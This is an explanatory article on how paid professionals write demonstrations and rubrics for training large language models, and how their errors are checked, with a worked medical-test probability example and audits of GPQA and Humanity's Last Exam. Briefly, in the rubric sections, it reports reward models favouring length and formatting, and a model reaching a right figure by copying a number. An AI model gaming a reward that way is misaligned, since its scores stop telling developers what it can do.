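# Expert-written training examples and grading rubrics for frontier AI models

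## What expert-written answers and rubrics are, and where they enter training

Companies that build large language models pay doctors, lawyers, scientists, teachers and other professionals to write demonstrations and rubrics. A demonstration is a prompt together with the answer the model should learn to imitate. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for judging the model's own answers. Companies use demonstrations in a training stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and they increasingly use rubrics in the next stage, reinforcement learning. They also use rubrics to test finished models.

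Suppose an expert is working on this question. A patient tests positive for a disease that 1% of people have. The test detects the disease in 90% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 9% of those who do not. How likely is it that she has the disease?

Her chance of being ill is about 9%, much lower than the tempting answer of 90%. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and the test detects 9 of them. It also flags 9% of the 990 healthy people, or about 89. So about 98 people test positive, and only 9 of them are ill. This assumes that nothing else sets her apart from the general population. A doctor who knew she had symptoms would start from a figure higher than 1%.

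### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer gathers an enormous body of text and trains the model to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) puts the amount at 1 to 15 trillion tokens for leading models, about four fifths of it from web pages. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The RLHF Book's chapter on the next stage, *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, gives the example of a base model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Given the patient's question, such a model might well continue with the next item of a statistics exam.

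SFT continues the same kind of prediction on demonstrations. For a prompt *x* and an expert's answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, with *T* tokens in all, the quantity that training lowers (the loss) is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, assigns to the expert's next token, given the prompt and the preceding part of the expert's answer. The loss is the mean negative logarithm of those probabilities, and it reaches zero only if the model gives every expert token a probability of 1. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) multiplies the token probabilities to get the probability of the whole solution, and uses the negative logarithm of that product as its loss. This equals the sum of the negative logarithms of the token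 probabilities, so dividing it by *T* gives the mean above. Developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers, not questions.

For example, suppose the expert's answer reads "the chance is about 9%", and after the word "about" the model gives "90" a probability of 0.60 and "9" a probability of 0.10. The token "9" then adds −ln 0.10, or 2.3, to the sum. If training raises its probability to 0.80, it adds only 0.22. The formula doesn't take into account whether 9% is correct. If the expert had written 90%, training would have taught the model to answer 90%, so the accuracy of the demonstration matters a great deal.

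How developers take the average determines how much each answer counts. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on an NVIDIA model, describes two rounds of SFT. The first averages over all answer tokens in a batch of conversations, so a 2,000-token solution counts a hundred times as much as a 20-token reply. The second averages within each conversation and then across conversations, so the two count equally.

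The texts that models are trained to imitate have grown longer, because reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly defines the target as a long rationale followed by the final answer. According to the survey, training on such texts teaches a model real problem-solving and not just surface patterns. The loss cannot establish this, because it is calculated the same way for reasoning tokens as for all others.

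### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does away with the fixed target. The model, which at this stage goes by the name of policy, writes its own answers to a prompt. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the aim as

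$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

which is the average reward *r* over prompts *x* from the training set and answers *y* that the policy itself produces. In SFT, by contrast, the model always predicts the next word of an expert's text. In use it has to continue its own text, and an early slip can lead it into passages unlike anything in the demonstrations, where further errors pile up. Jiang and colleagues count this among the known weaknesses of imitation.

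The two methods are nonetheless closely related. Jiang and colleagues present an argument from earlier work that SFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an unusual reward. The reward is zero for every answer except a word-for-word copy of the expert's, for which it is 1 divided by the probability that the policy gave that copy. Under this scheme, an answer that correctly puts the patient's chance at "roughly one in eleven" gets no reward if the expert worded it differently, whereas a reward based on content can give it credit.

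Developers usually run the two stages in sequence, SFT first. A model that cannot yet follow an instruction produces few answers worth reinforcing.

### InstructGPT and the people who wrote for it

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its GPT-3 model, is the standard early example of the whole sequence. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

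1. Contractors wrote demonstrations, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
2. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs from best to worst. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which of two outputs they would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning on about 31,000 further prompts trained the fine-tuned model to score well with the reward model.

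The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In about 73% of comparisons, they also preferred the full InstructGPT to a version trained only with SFT, so the later steps added a good deal to what the model had learned from demonstrations. The contractors might have been biased toward a model trained on their own preferences, but a separate group who had produced no training data ranked the models similarly.

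OpenAI hired about 40 people for this work through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It screened candidates on how closely they agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking outputs, and on how well they answered sensitive prompts, but it did not test knowledge of any profession. Of the 19 who answered a survey, ten had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, seven had a master's and none had a doctorate. The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens on prompts contractors wrote and 88 on prompts from OpenAI's customers.

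*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging answers in HealthBench, a test built on 5,000 medical conversations and released in 2025, three years after InstructGPT. It also lists collections in law and finance whose criteria professionals wrote without a model's help. Projects probably turned to experts because models stopped making mistakes that anyone can see. Most people can tell whether a story about a frog follows its instructions, but most would miss the error in a fluent paragraph that wrongly tells a patient she is 90% likely to be ill. Because InstructGPT covered general requests and HealthBench covers medicine, the contrast between them is weak evidence about hiring across the industry, and it does not show when the shift happened.

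Models now write some of the demonstrations that people used to write. Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, human-written sets of as few as 10,000 examples gave the best results available. Today, according to the RLHF Book, large sets of model-written answers work best on most tasks. They are also much cheaper than demonstrations written by experts.

### What a rubric is

The physicians' criteria are rubrics in the sense this field borrowed from educational testing. Chen and colleagues define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. They require the criteria to be in plain language, related to one another in a stated way, separable into independent units, and checkable one at a time with the same result each time. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric more loosely, as specifying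 what counts as each level of performance on several dimensions. The definitions differ mostly in how finely the rubric divides the judgment in advance. Three forms of rubric are in use, shown here with invented marks for an answer to the patient's question.

| Form | What the grader returns | An answer to the patient's question |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | One overall mark | 7 out of 10 |
| Analytic | A grade on each of several dimensions | Accuracy 5 out of 5, clarity 3 out of 5, tone 4 out of 5 |
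| Atomic | Yes or no for each item | "Gives a probability of about 9%": yes. "Explains that most positive results come from healthy people": no |

The grader applies the rubric, and in training it is nearly always another language model. A holistic mark is quick to give but hard to dispute, because it comes without reasons. Chen and colleagues treat it more as a forerunner of the rubric than as a type of rubric. An analytic grade shows where an answer is weak but leaves the grader to decide what separates a 3 from a 4 on clarity. Atomic items, such as HealthBench's criteria, remove that decision because the grader judges, in Chen and colleagues' phrasing, "whether" and not "how much".

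Most rubrics apply to the final answer, and some apply to the steps that led to it. Grading the steps is useful for the patient's question because the test's false-positive rate is 9% and the correct answer is also about 9%. A model could therefore give the right figure by copying a number from the question, without any reasoning.

### Why rubrics are used where no program can check the answer

In mathematics and programming, a developer can often train a model without expert-written answers or rubrics. A short program compares the model's result with the known answer, or runs its code against a set of tests, and the outcome is the reward. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has worked very well, but it needs an answer that a program can check. A program can check the figure of 9%, but not a reply to the patient, which should explain why the figure is so low and suggest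 a second test, without implying that a positive result means nothing. Two good replies may have almost no sentences in common, so no exact match or test suite will identify both as good.

A reward model of InstructGPT's kind can score such replies, since it needs only people's preferences between pairs of answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, object that reward models tend to favor superficial features such as length and formatting, and that they need many comparisons. The score also comes without a reason, so no one can tell from it whether the reward model has learned to favor long replies to the patient.

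Gunjal and colleagues present the rubric as a middle ground. Each prompt gets its own list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, and the verdicts are combined into a single reward. A program-checked answer is then a special case, a rubric with one criterion judged by exact comparison. For any other kind of criterion, a language model has to read the reply and decide whether it meets the criterion. "Suggests a second test" is easier to judge than "is a good answer", but the model can still be wrong.

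### The spread of rubrics

Reinforcement learning used written criteria some years before the word "rubric" became common. Shan and Shao trace this practice back to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model judged answers against a fixed list of general principles. In 2024, a method called Rule Based Rewards used written rules directly in the reward, mainly for safe behaviour. Both methods applied broad standards to many prompts, while newer methods use criteria written for each prompt. For example, the patient's question gets an item about false positives that would make no sense for a question about a lease.

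Chen and colleagues date the large-scale use of rubrics as rewards to 2025 and 2026. They connect it to the success of verifiable rewards, which showed how many tasks had no verifier. By 2026, they find researchers working on systems in which models generate and revise their own criteria.

Some researchers have produced more rubrics without more work from experts. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 20,000 prompts in medicine and a similar number in science. Human-written rubrics were scarce in both fields, so they had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, using reference answers as a substitute for expert guidance.

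## How experts write demonstrations

Models now write many demonstrations and rubrics, but developers still spend a lot on professionals' work. Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI developers, says it pays them about $2 million a day, according to Fortune (2026). To add a demonstration that answers the question about the positive medical test, a developer needs someone to find a suitable doctor, explain to her what a good answer looks like, and check what she writes before it goes into the training set.

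### Recruitment, tests and pay

Developers often hire experts through a data company such as Mercor or Handshake AI. Scale AI, which helped recruit workers for InstructGPT, has run the platform Outlier since 2023. Nieman Lab names OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft as customers and found reporters with more than ten years' experience among the workers.

According to Contrary Research, everyone who applies to Mercor has a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, which asks about their résumé and follows up on their answers. Candidates can retake the interview up to three times. For some roles, they do a written exercise before the interview, using a rubric to analyze a prompt and a model's response. Mercor's staff then review the interview.

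Meta tested for different skills when it hired people to write for its Llama 2 model. *Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests:

1. A 50-minute test covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates needed 90% on the first part to go on to the other two.
2. A set of 42 questions covered sensitive topics and the ranking of answers, and included two answers for candidates to write. They had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the questions and score 4 out of 5 for their writing.
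3. In a further 31 questions, candidates graded and ranked answers. They passed if they agreed with Meta's own team on more than 26.
4. Candidates wrote responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts. Meta's team marked these by hand, and an average above 4 was a pass.

None of these tests covered medicine, law or any other profession. A candidate who thought that a medical test's 90% detection rate meant a 90% chance of illness after a positive result could well have passed all four.

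*PLLuM* (2025), the paper on a family of Polish language models, describes a selection test that was closer to the annotators' job of judging model answers. Candidates rated answers on a five-point scale for qualities such as factual correctness, safety and fairness. If an answer was wrong or incomplete, they wrote a better one.

Fortune found hourly rates in Mercor's job postings from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Mercor says the average is $86. At that rate, $2 million buys about 23,000 hours of work, or a day's work for roughly 2,900 people. Mercor says it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, so most of them probably work part time or only while a project lasts.

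The word "expert" also covers more than professionals working in their own field. In November 2026 the science journalist John Horgan received an email inviting him to join Mercor's network of "Generalist Experts". According to the email, which Horgan (2026) quotes in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, members write prompts and reference answers, and grade model output on general reasoning.

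### What the guidelines require

Once hired, the doctor receives written guidelines. Meta asked its writers for responses that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless. For the patient's question, a truthful response must give the correct probability, and an informative one must include more than the figure "9%". Meta also told writers to prioritize harmlessness over informativeness when a prompt could lead to a harmful response. Its examples of what to avoid included help with crimes, encouragement of dangerous behavior, abuse, and sexually explicit content.

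These rules are general enough to apply to both a poem and a medical answer, so they don't specify how long the answer should be, whether it should cite sources, or how much a doctor should explain to a colleague. Handshake AI's guidelines for Project Stagecraft, an OpenAI project, are more specific on some of this. Contractors have to list the references that a task depends on. They are also told to follow the workflows and standards of their own profession, and not to guess how much detail an AI will need. A doctor can therefore check whether her answer is complete by asking herself whether a colleague would need to ask a follow-up question.

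Format and tone need rules too, and these can be surprisingly detailed. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) describes the demonstrations used to train the Polish PLLuM models. In a correct Polish email, the first line after "Dear Sir," begins with a lowercase letter, and no comma follows the closing phrase before the signature. Many real emails break these rules, and early versions of the models followed them inconsistently. Adding fewer than 100 well-written emails to the training set fixed this. Equally few flawed examples could presumably teach a model to make errors, so it makes sense for developers to be strict about details that look trivial.

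Writers also need practice with the guidelines. For *NorEval* (2025), a set of Norwegian tests for language models, each annotator wrote two prompt-and-answer pairs as a training task and received feedback on them. Annotators then wrote 25 pairs from scratch. These pairs were for testing models, but the work is the same as writing demonstrations.

### Writing a realistic prompt

The patient's question reads like an exam problem because it includes every number needed and has a single number as its answer. A model that learns only from such prompts gets little practice with the way people ask for help at work.

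Project Stagecraft tries to collect prompts that are closer to real work. It uses about 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers, according to DigitalToday's summary of a Business Insider report on the project's guidelines. They cover jobs including livestock farming, composing music and flying passenger aircraft. One contractor said the work pays at least $50 an hour. Handshake AI advertises up to $500 an hour for other expert work, in postings with no direct link to OpenAI.

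A freelancer on the project starts with a "job persona" based on experience in an industry, then writes a prompt as if asking a colleague to do real work. The prompt must describe the persona's situation and goals, the references, and the deliverable, or finished product. Every step must be possible on a computer, because the project covers "knowledge work, not physical labor". In one example, the persona is a specialist nurse and the deliverable is a 10-page review of the medical literature on a disease.

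Following these rules, the doctor might rewrite the exam question like this:

> I'm a nurse in a family practice. A 46-year-old patient with no symptoms has tested positive in a routine screening. About 1% of people like her have the disease. The test detects 90% of cases but also flags 9% of healthy people. She's coming in at three o'clock and will ask me whether she has it. How likely is it, and what should I tell her?

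The arithmetic is the same, but the number alone is no longer enough. The nurse also needs to know what to say to a worried patient and what should happen next.

It isn't clear how much of Project Stagecraft's output ends up as demonstrations. DigitalToday describes the material as training data for ChatGPT, but the project's own training guide gives two other purposes, mapping economically relevant tasks and evaluating the model's capabilities. The reported instructions also mostly cover the prompt. They explain how to specify a 10-page review, but not whether the freelancer then has to write it.

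OpenAI and Handshake AI have also asked contractors to describe a task from a current or former job and upload the finished work they produced for it, such as spreadsheets, presentations or code, according to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment*, which draws on reporting by WIRED. These pairs have the same form as demonstrations, but OpenAI wants them as a human baseline to compare its models against.

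### Writing, editing and choosing answers

Once the prompt is finished, the doctor might write the answer herself, correct a model's draft, or choose between two answers from a model. Developers use all three methods.

Writing from scratch gives the expert the most control but usually takes the most work. She decides which calculation to show, what the nurse should say, and which warnings to include. On many projects she writes more than the answer. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* quotes a description of a project on which hundreds of people wrote prompts, then the ideal response to each, and then a checklist of criteria that defined it.

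Editing existing examples is a quicker way to start than writing new ones. Early in their project, Pęzik and colleagues adapted about 6,500 examples from three public datasets. Many were simplistic or wrong, so annotators had to correct them, and adapting existing data became less useful as the project went on. After the project trained its first models, annotators also held conversations with them and corrected the replies before adding them to the training set. The collection came to include more than 3,500 dialogues, averaging about 12 turns each.

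An edited answer tends to keep some of the draft's quirks. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a Polish email, in the style of OpenAI's GPT-4, asking a professor for an appointment. The email serves its purpose, but it opens with a word-for-word translation of "I hope this message finds you in good health", which no Polish writer would naturally use. An editor looking for factual errors could easily leave it in. She would probably also find it harder to notice a wrong number in a confidently worded draft than one she has to calculate herself.

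Some developers forbid writers to start from a chatbot's draft. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors on OpenAI projects may not use AI for their work, and that reviewers look for signs that they have. Even people who write every word themselves may sound like a model. Pęzik and colleagues found that their human writers had to learn the style of chatbot answers, which the researchers regard as a new register of language.

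Choosing between answers takes the least work. For Llama 2, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model, picked the better one, and rated how much better it was on a four-point scale. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons, roughly fifty for every demonstration it commissioned. It used them to train reward models like InstructGPT's, not as demonstrations.

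An expert who only chooses between responses cannot add anything to them. If both responses wrongly tell the nurse that her patient has a 90% chance of being ill, the doctor can only pick the one with the kinder wording. To correct the figure, the doctor has to edit a response or write the answer herself.

### A weak and a strong demonstration

Here are two made-up answers to the nurse's prompt, divided into parts. Both give the right probability.

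| Part | Weak demonstration | Strong demonstration | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | "Her chance of having the disease is about 9%," | "Her chance of having the disease is about 9%, or 1 in 11." | Both are correct. |
| Reason | "because the test has a 9% false-positive rate." | "Of 1,000 people like her, about 10 have the disease, and the test detects 9 of them. It also flags about 89 of the 990 who don't have it. So about 98 people test positive, and 9 of them are ill." | The weak reason is wrong. The two figures of 9% match by coincidence. |
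| What to tell her | "Tell her not to worry, as the result is almost certainly a mistake." | "Tell her that most people with this result don't have the disease, but that her chance has risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 11." | The weak advice is too reassuring. |
| Next step | None | "She needs a follow-up test, preferably of a different kind, to find out." | The weak answer is incomplete. |
| Assumptions | None | "This assumes that she has no family history or other risk factor. If she has one, her chance may be higher." | The weak answer is incomplete. |

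The weak answer gives the right figure for the wrong reason, and SFT would teach the false explanation as readily as the correct figure. The error does no harm to this patient, but it could harm others. Suppose the same test is used in a group where 10% of people have the disease. Of 1,000 people, 100 are ill and 900 are healthy. The test detects 90 of the ill and wrongly flags 81 of the healthy, so a positive result means a 53% chance of illness. A model that had learned to repeat the false-positive rate would still answer 9%.

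The gaps in the weak answer matter more for the patient. A nurse who followed it might send her home without a second test, even though 1 in 11 patients like her would be ill. The missing assumption is a smaller fault, but a nurse who knew of a family history would need that assumption stated.

### Review, revision and acceptance

At Meta, content managers read each demonstration before it could go into the training set. They approved it if it was consistent with the earlier dialogue, followed the prompt's instructions, had no grammar or spelling mistakes, and contained none of the forbidden content. If it needed only small changes to language, structure or style, they made them and approved it. If it needed major changes, they rejected it and wrote feedback on how to improve it.

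These four conditions did not include truth, although Meta had asked its writers to be truthful. The weak demonstration would probably have passed, because it is fluent and polite and answers both of the nurse's questions.

A reviewer has to know the subject or redo the calculation to catch a false explanation. In Project Stagecraft, Handshake AI reviews each contractor's work twice, and an expert from the industry checks the details of the job in one of those reviews. OpenAI reportedly carries out a third review. *NorEval* used a cheaper method in which annotators judged one another's pairs and edited them when necessary.

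After approval, the developer decides how much of the material to use. Pęzik and colleagues had 47,295 examples that people had written or adapted, and trained on 38,106 of them, which made up 49% of the training set. Another 44% came from existing language resources, such as annotated texts and dictionaries, which the team automatically converted into questions and answers. Models wrote the remaining 7%. The converted examples were so repetitive that they could make the model less fluent in conversation, so by default the team took no more than 1,000 from any one resource.

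Most of the human-written examples were everyday requests. About 43% were knowledge questions and 25% were requests to write a text. Only about 2% included step-by-step reasoning.

### How much human-written data developers use

For Llama 2, Meta started with public datasets of demonstrations, but found that much of the available third-party data was too low in quality and too uniform, especially for conversation. Its results improved notably when it set aside millions of those examples and used a smaller number of carefully written ones from its own paid writers. Data from different vendors also led to models of markedly different quality. Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations because it concluded that tens of thousands were enough.

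Meta had another reason to stop collecting human-written answers. Its researchers compared the human-written answers in 180 examples with answers from the model they had just fine-tuned. To their surprise, the model's answers were often as good, so they decided to have annotators spend more of their time comparing answers instead. The check was small, and Meta had not tested its writers' knowledge of any profession, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model in 2023 could have matched a doctor's answer to a medical question.

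Few developers publish even this much. Pęzik and colleagues found that the vast majority of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, came without the demonstrations used to train them and with very little documentation, if any. They attributed this to legal and business reasons. For such models, outsiders cannot tell how many demonstrations people wrote, who wrote them, or how many answers reviewers rejected.

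Some details about closed commercial models come from leaks, such as the Project Stagecraft rules that Business Insider obtained and made public. The leaked figures include the number of freelancers and their pay, but not the number of finished tasks or the share that failed review.

### What professionals say about the work

Some professionals see the work as a useful contribution. Mike Prokop, an anesthesiologist in California, says that models are still poor at deeper reasoning and that experts are teaching them not to present false claims as facts. He told CBS News that he doesn't expect to become obsolete, because "it still takes a person to put a breathing tube in". In the same report, which WDEF carried as *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, Florida lawyer and teacher Brett Brosseit says he thinks working closely with AI helps people adapt as it changes their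 occupations, though he has an interest in saying so because he is a consultant for Handshake AI.

Others take the work because they have lost their jobs. One worker, Katya, had lost hers to ChatGPT and urgently needed a new place to live when she applied, according to an account quoted in Briefly. The idea of training a model to do a bad version of her old job depressed her. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a reporter who has worked for Meta compares the AI to a car and the people to its fuel.

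Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of such workers for The Verge. Longreads describes the conditions he found as low-paying and precarious, and quotes a screenwriter who calls the work "the gig economy to the very extreme". Dzieza also writes that people can earn decent money if they are fast and lucky, have the right expertise, and keep up with each platform's productivity measures. Low and precarious earnings can be consistent with Mercor's average of $86 an hour, because a high hourly rate doesn't help much in a week when the platform has no tasks.

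## Checking that expert work is correct and is the expert's own

A reviewer who misses the false explanation in the weak answer to the nurse could just as easily miss that the doctor had pasted in a chatbot's answer. Developers can catch errors in several ways, though none catches every error, and pasted text is harder to detect.

### Ways to check an answer

A second expert can answer the same question without seeing the first expert's answer. A doctor who has just read that the chance is 9% "because the test has a 9% false-positive rate" may accept that explanation. If she sees only the nurse's message, she has to do the calculation herself. Comparing the two explanations then exposes the false one. This check takes about as much work as writing the answer again, and it works better for the figure than for the advice to the patient, which two good doctors may word quite differently.

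If the two doctors disagree, an adjudicator, often a more senior expert, reads both answers and the reasons for them. She can choose one answer, combine them or discard the question. A majority vote would be cheaper, but if two out of three doctors gave the tempting answer of 90%, their mistake would enter the training set.

Reviewers need checking too. A developer can mix hidden test items into a reviewer's work, such as ten answers that each contain a planted error among 200 ordinary ones. A reviewer who overlooks 30% of such errors has about a 3% chance of catching all ten. Hidden items are less useful for testing writers, because someone still has to mark each written answer.

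Spot audits estimate how many errors remain after these checks. The developer draws a random sample of accepted answers and pays experts to work through them in full. If they find 10 wrong answers in a sample of 200, the best estimate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 9%. The sample has to be random because an audit of only suspicious answers gives no error rate for the rest.

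Software can also compare answers. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to recheck Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Several models each attempted every question eight times, and their answers were compared with the official one. The comparison allowed for differences in format and small differences in number, so "9%", "0.09" and "1 in 11" would all match. Because models can share a mistake, the researchers treated a mismatch as evidence for human adjudicators to weigh, not as proof that the official answer was wrong.

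### Inter-rater agreement and Cohen's kappa

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people who judge the same items separately reach the same verdicts. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but this can be misleading when nearly all the items deserve the same verdict.

In two made-up cases, two doctors each review the same 100 demonstrations, accept or reject each one, and agree on 90.

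| | Few rejections | Many rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 90 | 45 |
| Only the first doctor accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second doctor accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Both reject | 0 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

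$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each doctor gave the same number of acceptances at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

When rejections are few, each doctor accepts 95 of the 100 answers. By chance, both would accept 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, and both would reject 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, slightly more than the doctors' actual 90%. They reject ten answers between them but never the same one, so the developer learns almost nothing from their reviews about which answers are faulty. When rejections are common, 90% agreement is far above the 50% that chance would give.

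With so few rejections, kappa depends on a handful of verdicts. If each doctor had rejected five answers and only one answer was rejected by both, kappa would have been 0.16. Kappa also measures only whether the doctors agree, so it would not reveal an error they share. Two doctors who mistakenly believe that a positive result means a 90% chance of illness would accept and reject the same answers.

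### GPQA

Developers rarely publish the demonstrations they buy, so the best public evidence about experts' error rates comes from tests. People who write these tests do similar work, since they supply a question, a correct answer and usually an explanation.

GPQA, released in 2023, is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the subject wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same subject answered them. Writers could revise a question after the first specialist's feedback, before a second specialist tried it. Skilled people from other fields then tried the questions with unrestricted web access, spending more than half an hour on each on average. The specialists chose the official answer about 65% of the time, compared with 34% for the non-specialists and 25% for random guessing.

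The gap shows that the questions require specialist knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that the official answers are correct. The specialists disagreed with those answers about a third of the time. Some of these disagreements came from the specialists' own mistakes, so the disagreement rate is not the error rate of the official answers. Excluding the clear mistakes that the specialists later recognized raises their score to 74%.

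GPQA also has a stricter subset, GPQA Diamond, containing questions that specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September because models scored too high for the test to separate them. These scores suggest that few of the official answers are wrong, although models may have memorized some of those answers.

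### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has had more trouble with wrong answers. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, wanted a harder test because models already scored above 90% on popular ones, as they explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). So they accepted only questions that leading models failed to answer.

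Keeping only the questions that models fail makes a test harder, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer. If models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, only 190 of those remain. The models will hardly ever match a wrong official answer, so nearly all of the 50 faulty questions remain too. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

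Human reviewers could have removed many of the faulty questions, but they had little time for each. Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). An expert can redo the patient's calculation in that time, but can rarely check a claim about an obscure chemical reaction.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used one of its agents and independent experts to check the answers. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions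 (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

The 30% figure is itself uncertain, because a published paper can be wrong and a question's author may know of newer work. FutureHouse also had an interest in showing what its agent could do.

The test's makers, Phan and colleagues, replied with lower figures for expert disagreement, 15.4% for the whole test and about 18% for a sample of questions in biology, chemistry and health. Their audits gave question authors a chance to answer objections. Counting a single expert's objection as disagreement, which they consider close to FutureHouse's approach, raised the 18% to 25%. Most of the gap between the two sides' figures may therefore come from how they counted disagreement.

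The number of objections needed to reject a question strongly affects how many sound questions are lost. If three experts review a sound question and each has an independent 5% chance of objecting by mistake, the chance that at least one objects is about 14%, but the chance that at least two do is under 1%. Rejecting questions after a single objection catches more faulty ones but also discards more good ones.

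### The corrected versions

Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba made the most detailed correction. Independent experts first judged each question, its final answer and its explanation separately. Models then attempted the questions, and afterward Alibaba's own experts decided whether to keep each one as it was. Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged.

If a question looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and a final reviewer chose one or combined them. The reviewer had to change as little as possible and preserve what the question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The researchers could not settle the remaining 689, sometimes because experts still disagreed, so they labeled each with the kind of expertise it needed.

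The researchers' list of possible defects includes ambiguous wording, missing assumptions and formatting errors as well as wrong answers. They were also cautious about placing questions in the unchanged group. The results therefore don't show that three quarters of the official answers were wrong.

Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected test than on the original. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. This suggests the original test often marked correct answers as wrong. But the reviewers saw models' answers while deciding on the corrections, which may have biased some corrections toward answers models tend to give.

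Zhai and colleagues list 19 types of defect, ten of which concern the explanation, including reasoning that reaches its conclusion through a subtle error. Yet they used the explanation mainly to help find problems in the question or answer, which makes sense for a test that scores only the final answer. That approach would be too lenient for a demonstration, because the model learns the explanation as well as the answer.

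The makers have also been revising the test. They maintain a version called HLE-Rolling, and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a release from September 17, 2026 that followed a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. The release also replaced some easy questions with harder ones that the makers had kept private. The makers want researchers to have a test they can use once models reach the original's "noise ceiling". If 15% of the official answers were wrong, for instance, even a model that answered every question correctly could score only about 85%.

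HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, followed in October. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Of the models Artificial Analysis (2026) tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 68% overall, 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge. Artificial Analysis does not explain how the makers chose or corrected the questions, and the lower knowledge score could be due to harder questions, more faulty answers or both.

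Errors are probably less common in ordinary demonstrations than these rates suggest, since a doctor who answers a nurse's everyday question doesn't have to stump a model. But a company that paid only for prompts on which its model failed would run the same risk that Humanity's Last Exam did.

### Experts who use chatbots

A correct answer may not be the expert's own. In September 2026, Cox reported that companies had dismissed contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI in their work. One contractor told him that "people are let go for it all the time". Another, who explained using AI by saying "I just needed a little boost", showed him what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

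Developers object to experts submitting model-written answers, even though they knowingly train on many such answers. When developers generate answers themselves, they can choose the model and filter its output. If a doctor pastes in a chatbot's reply, the developer pays for medical judgment but may not get any, and the reply may contain the error the doctor was supposed to correct.

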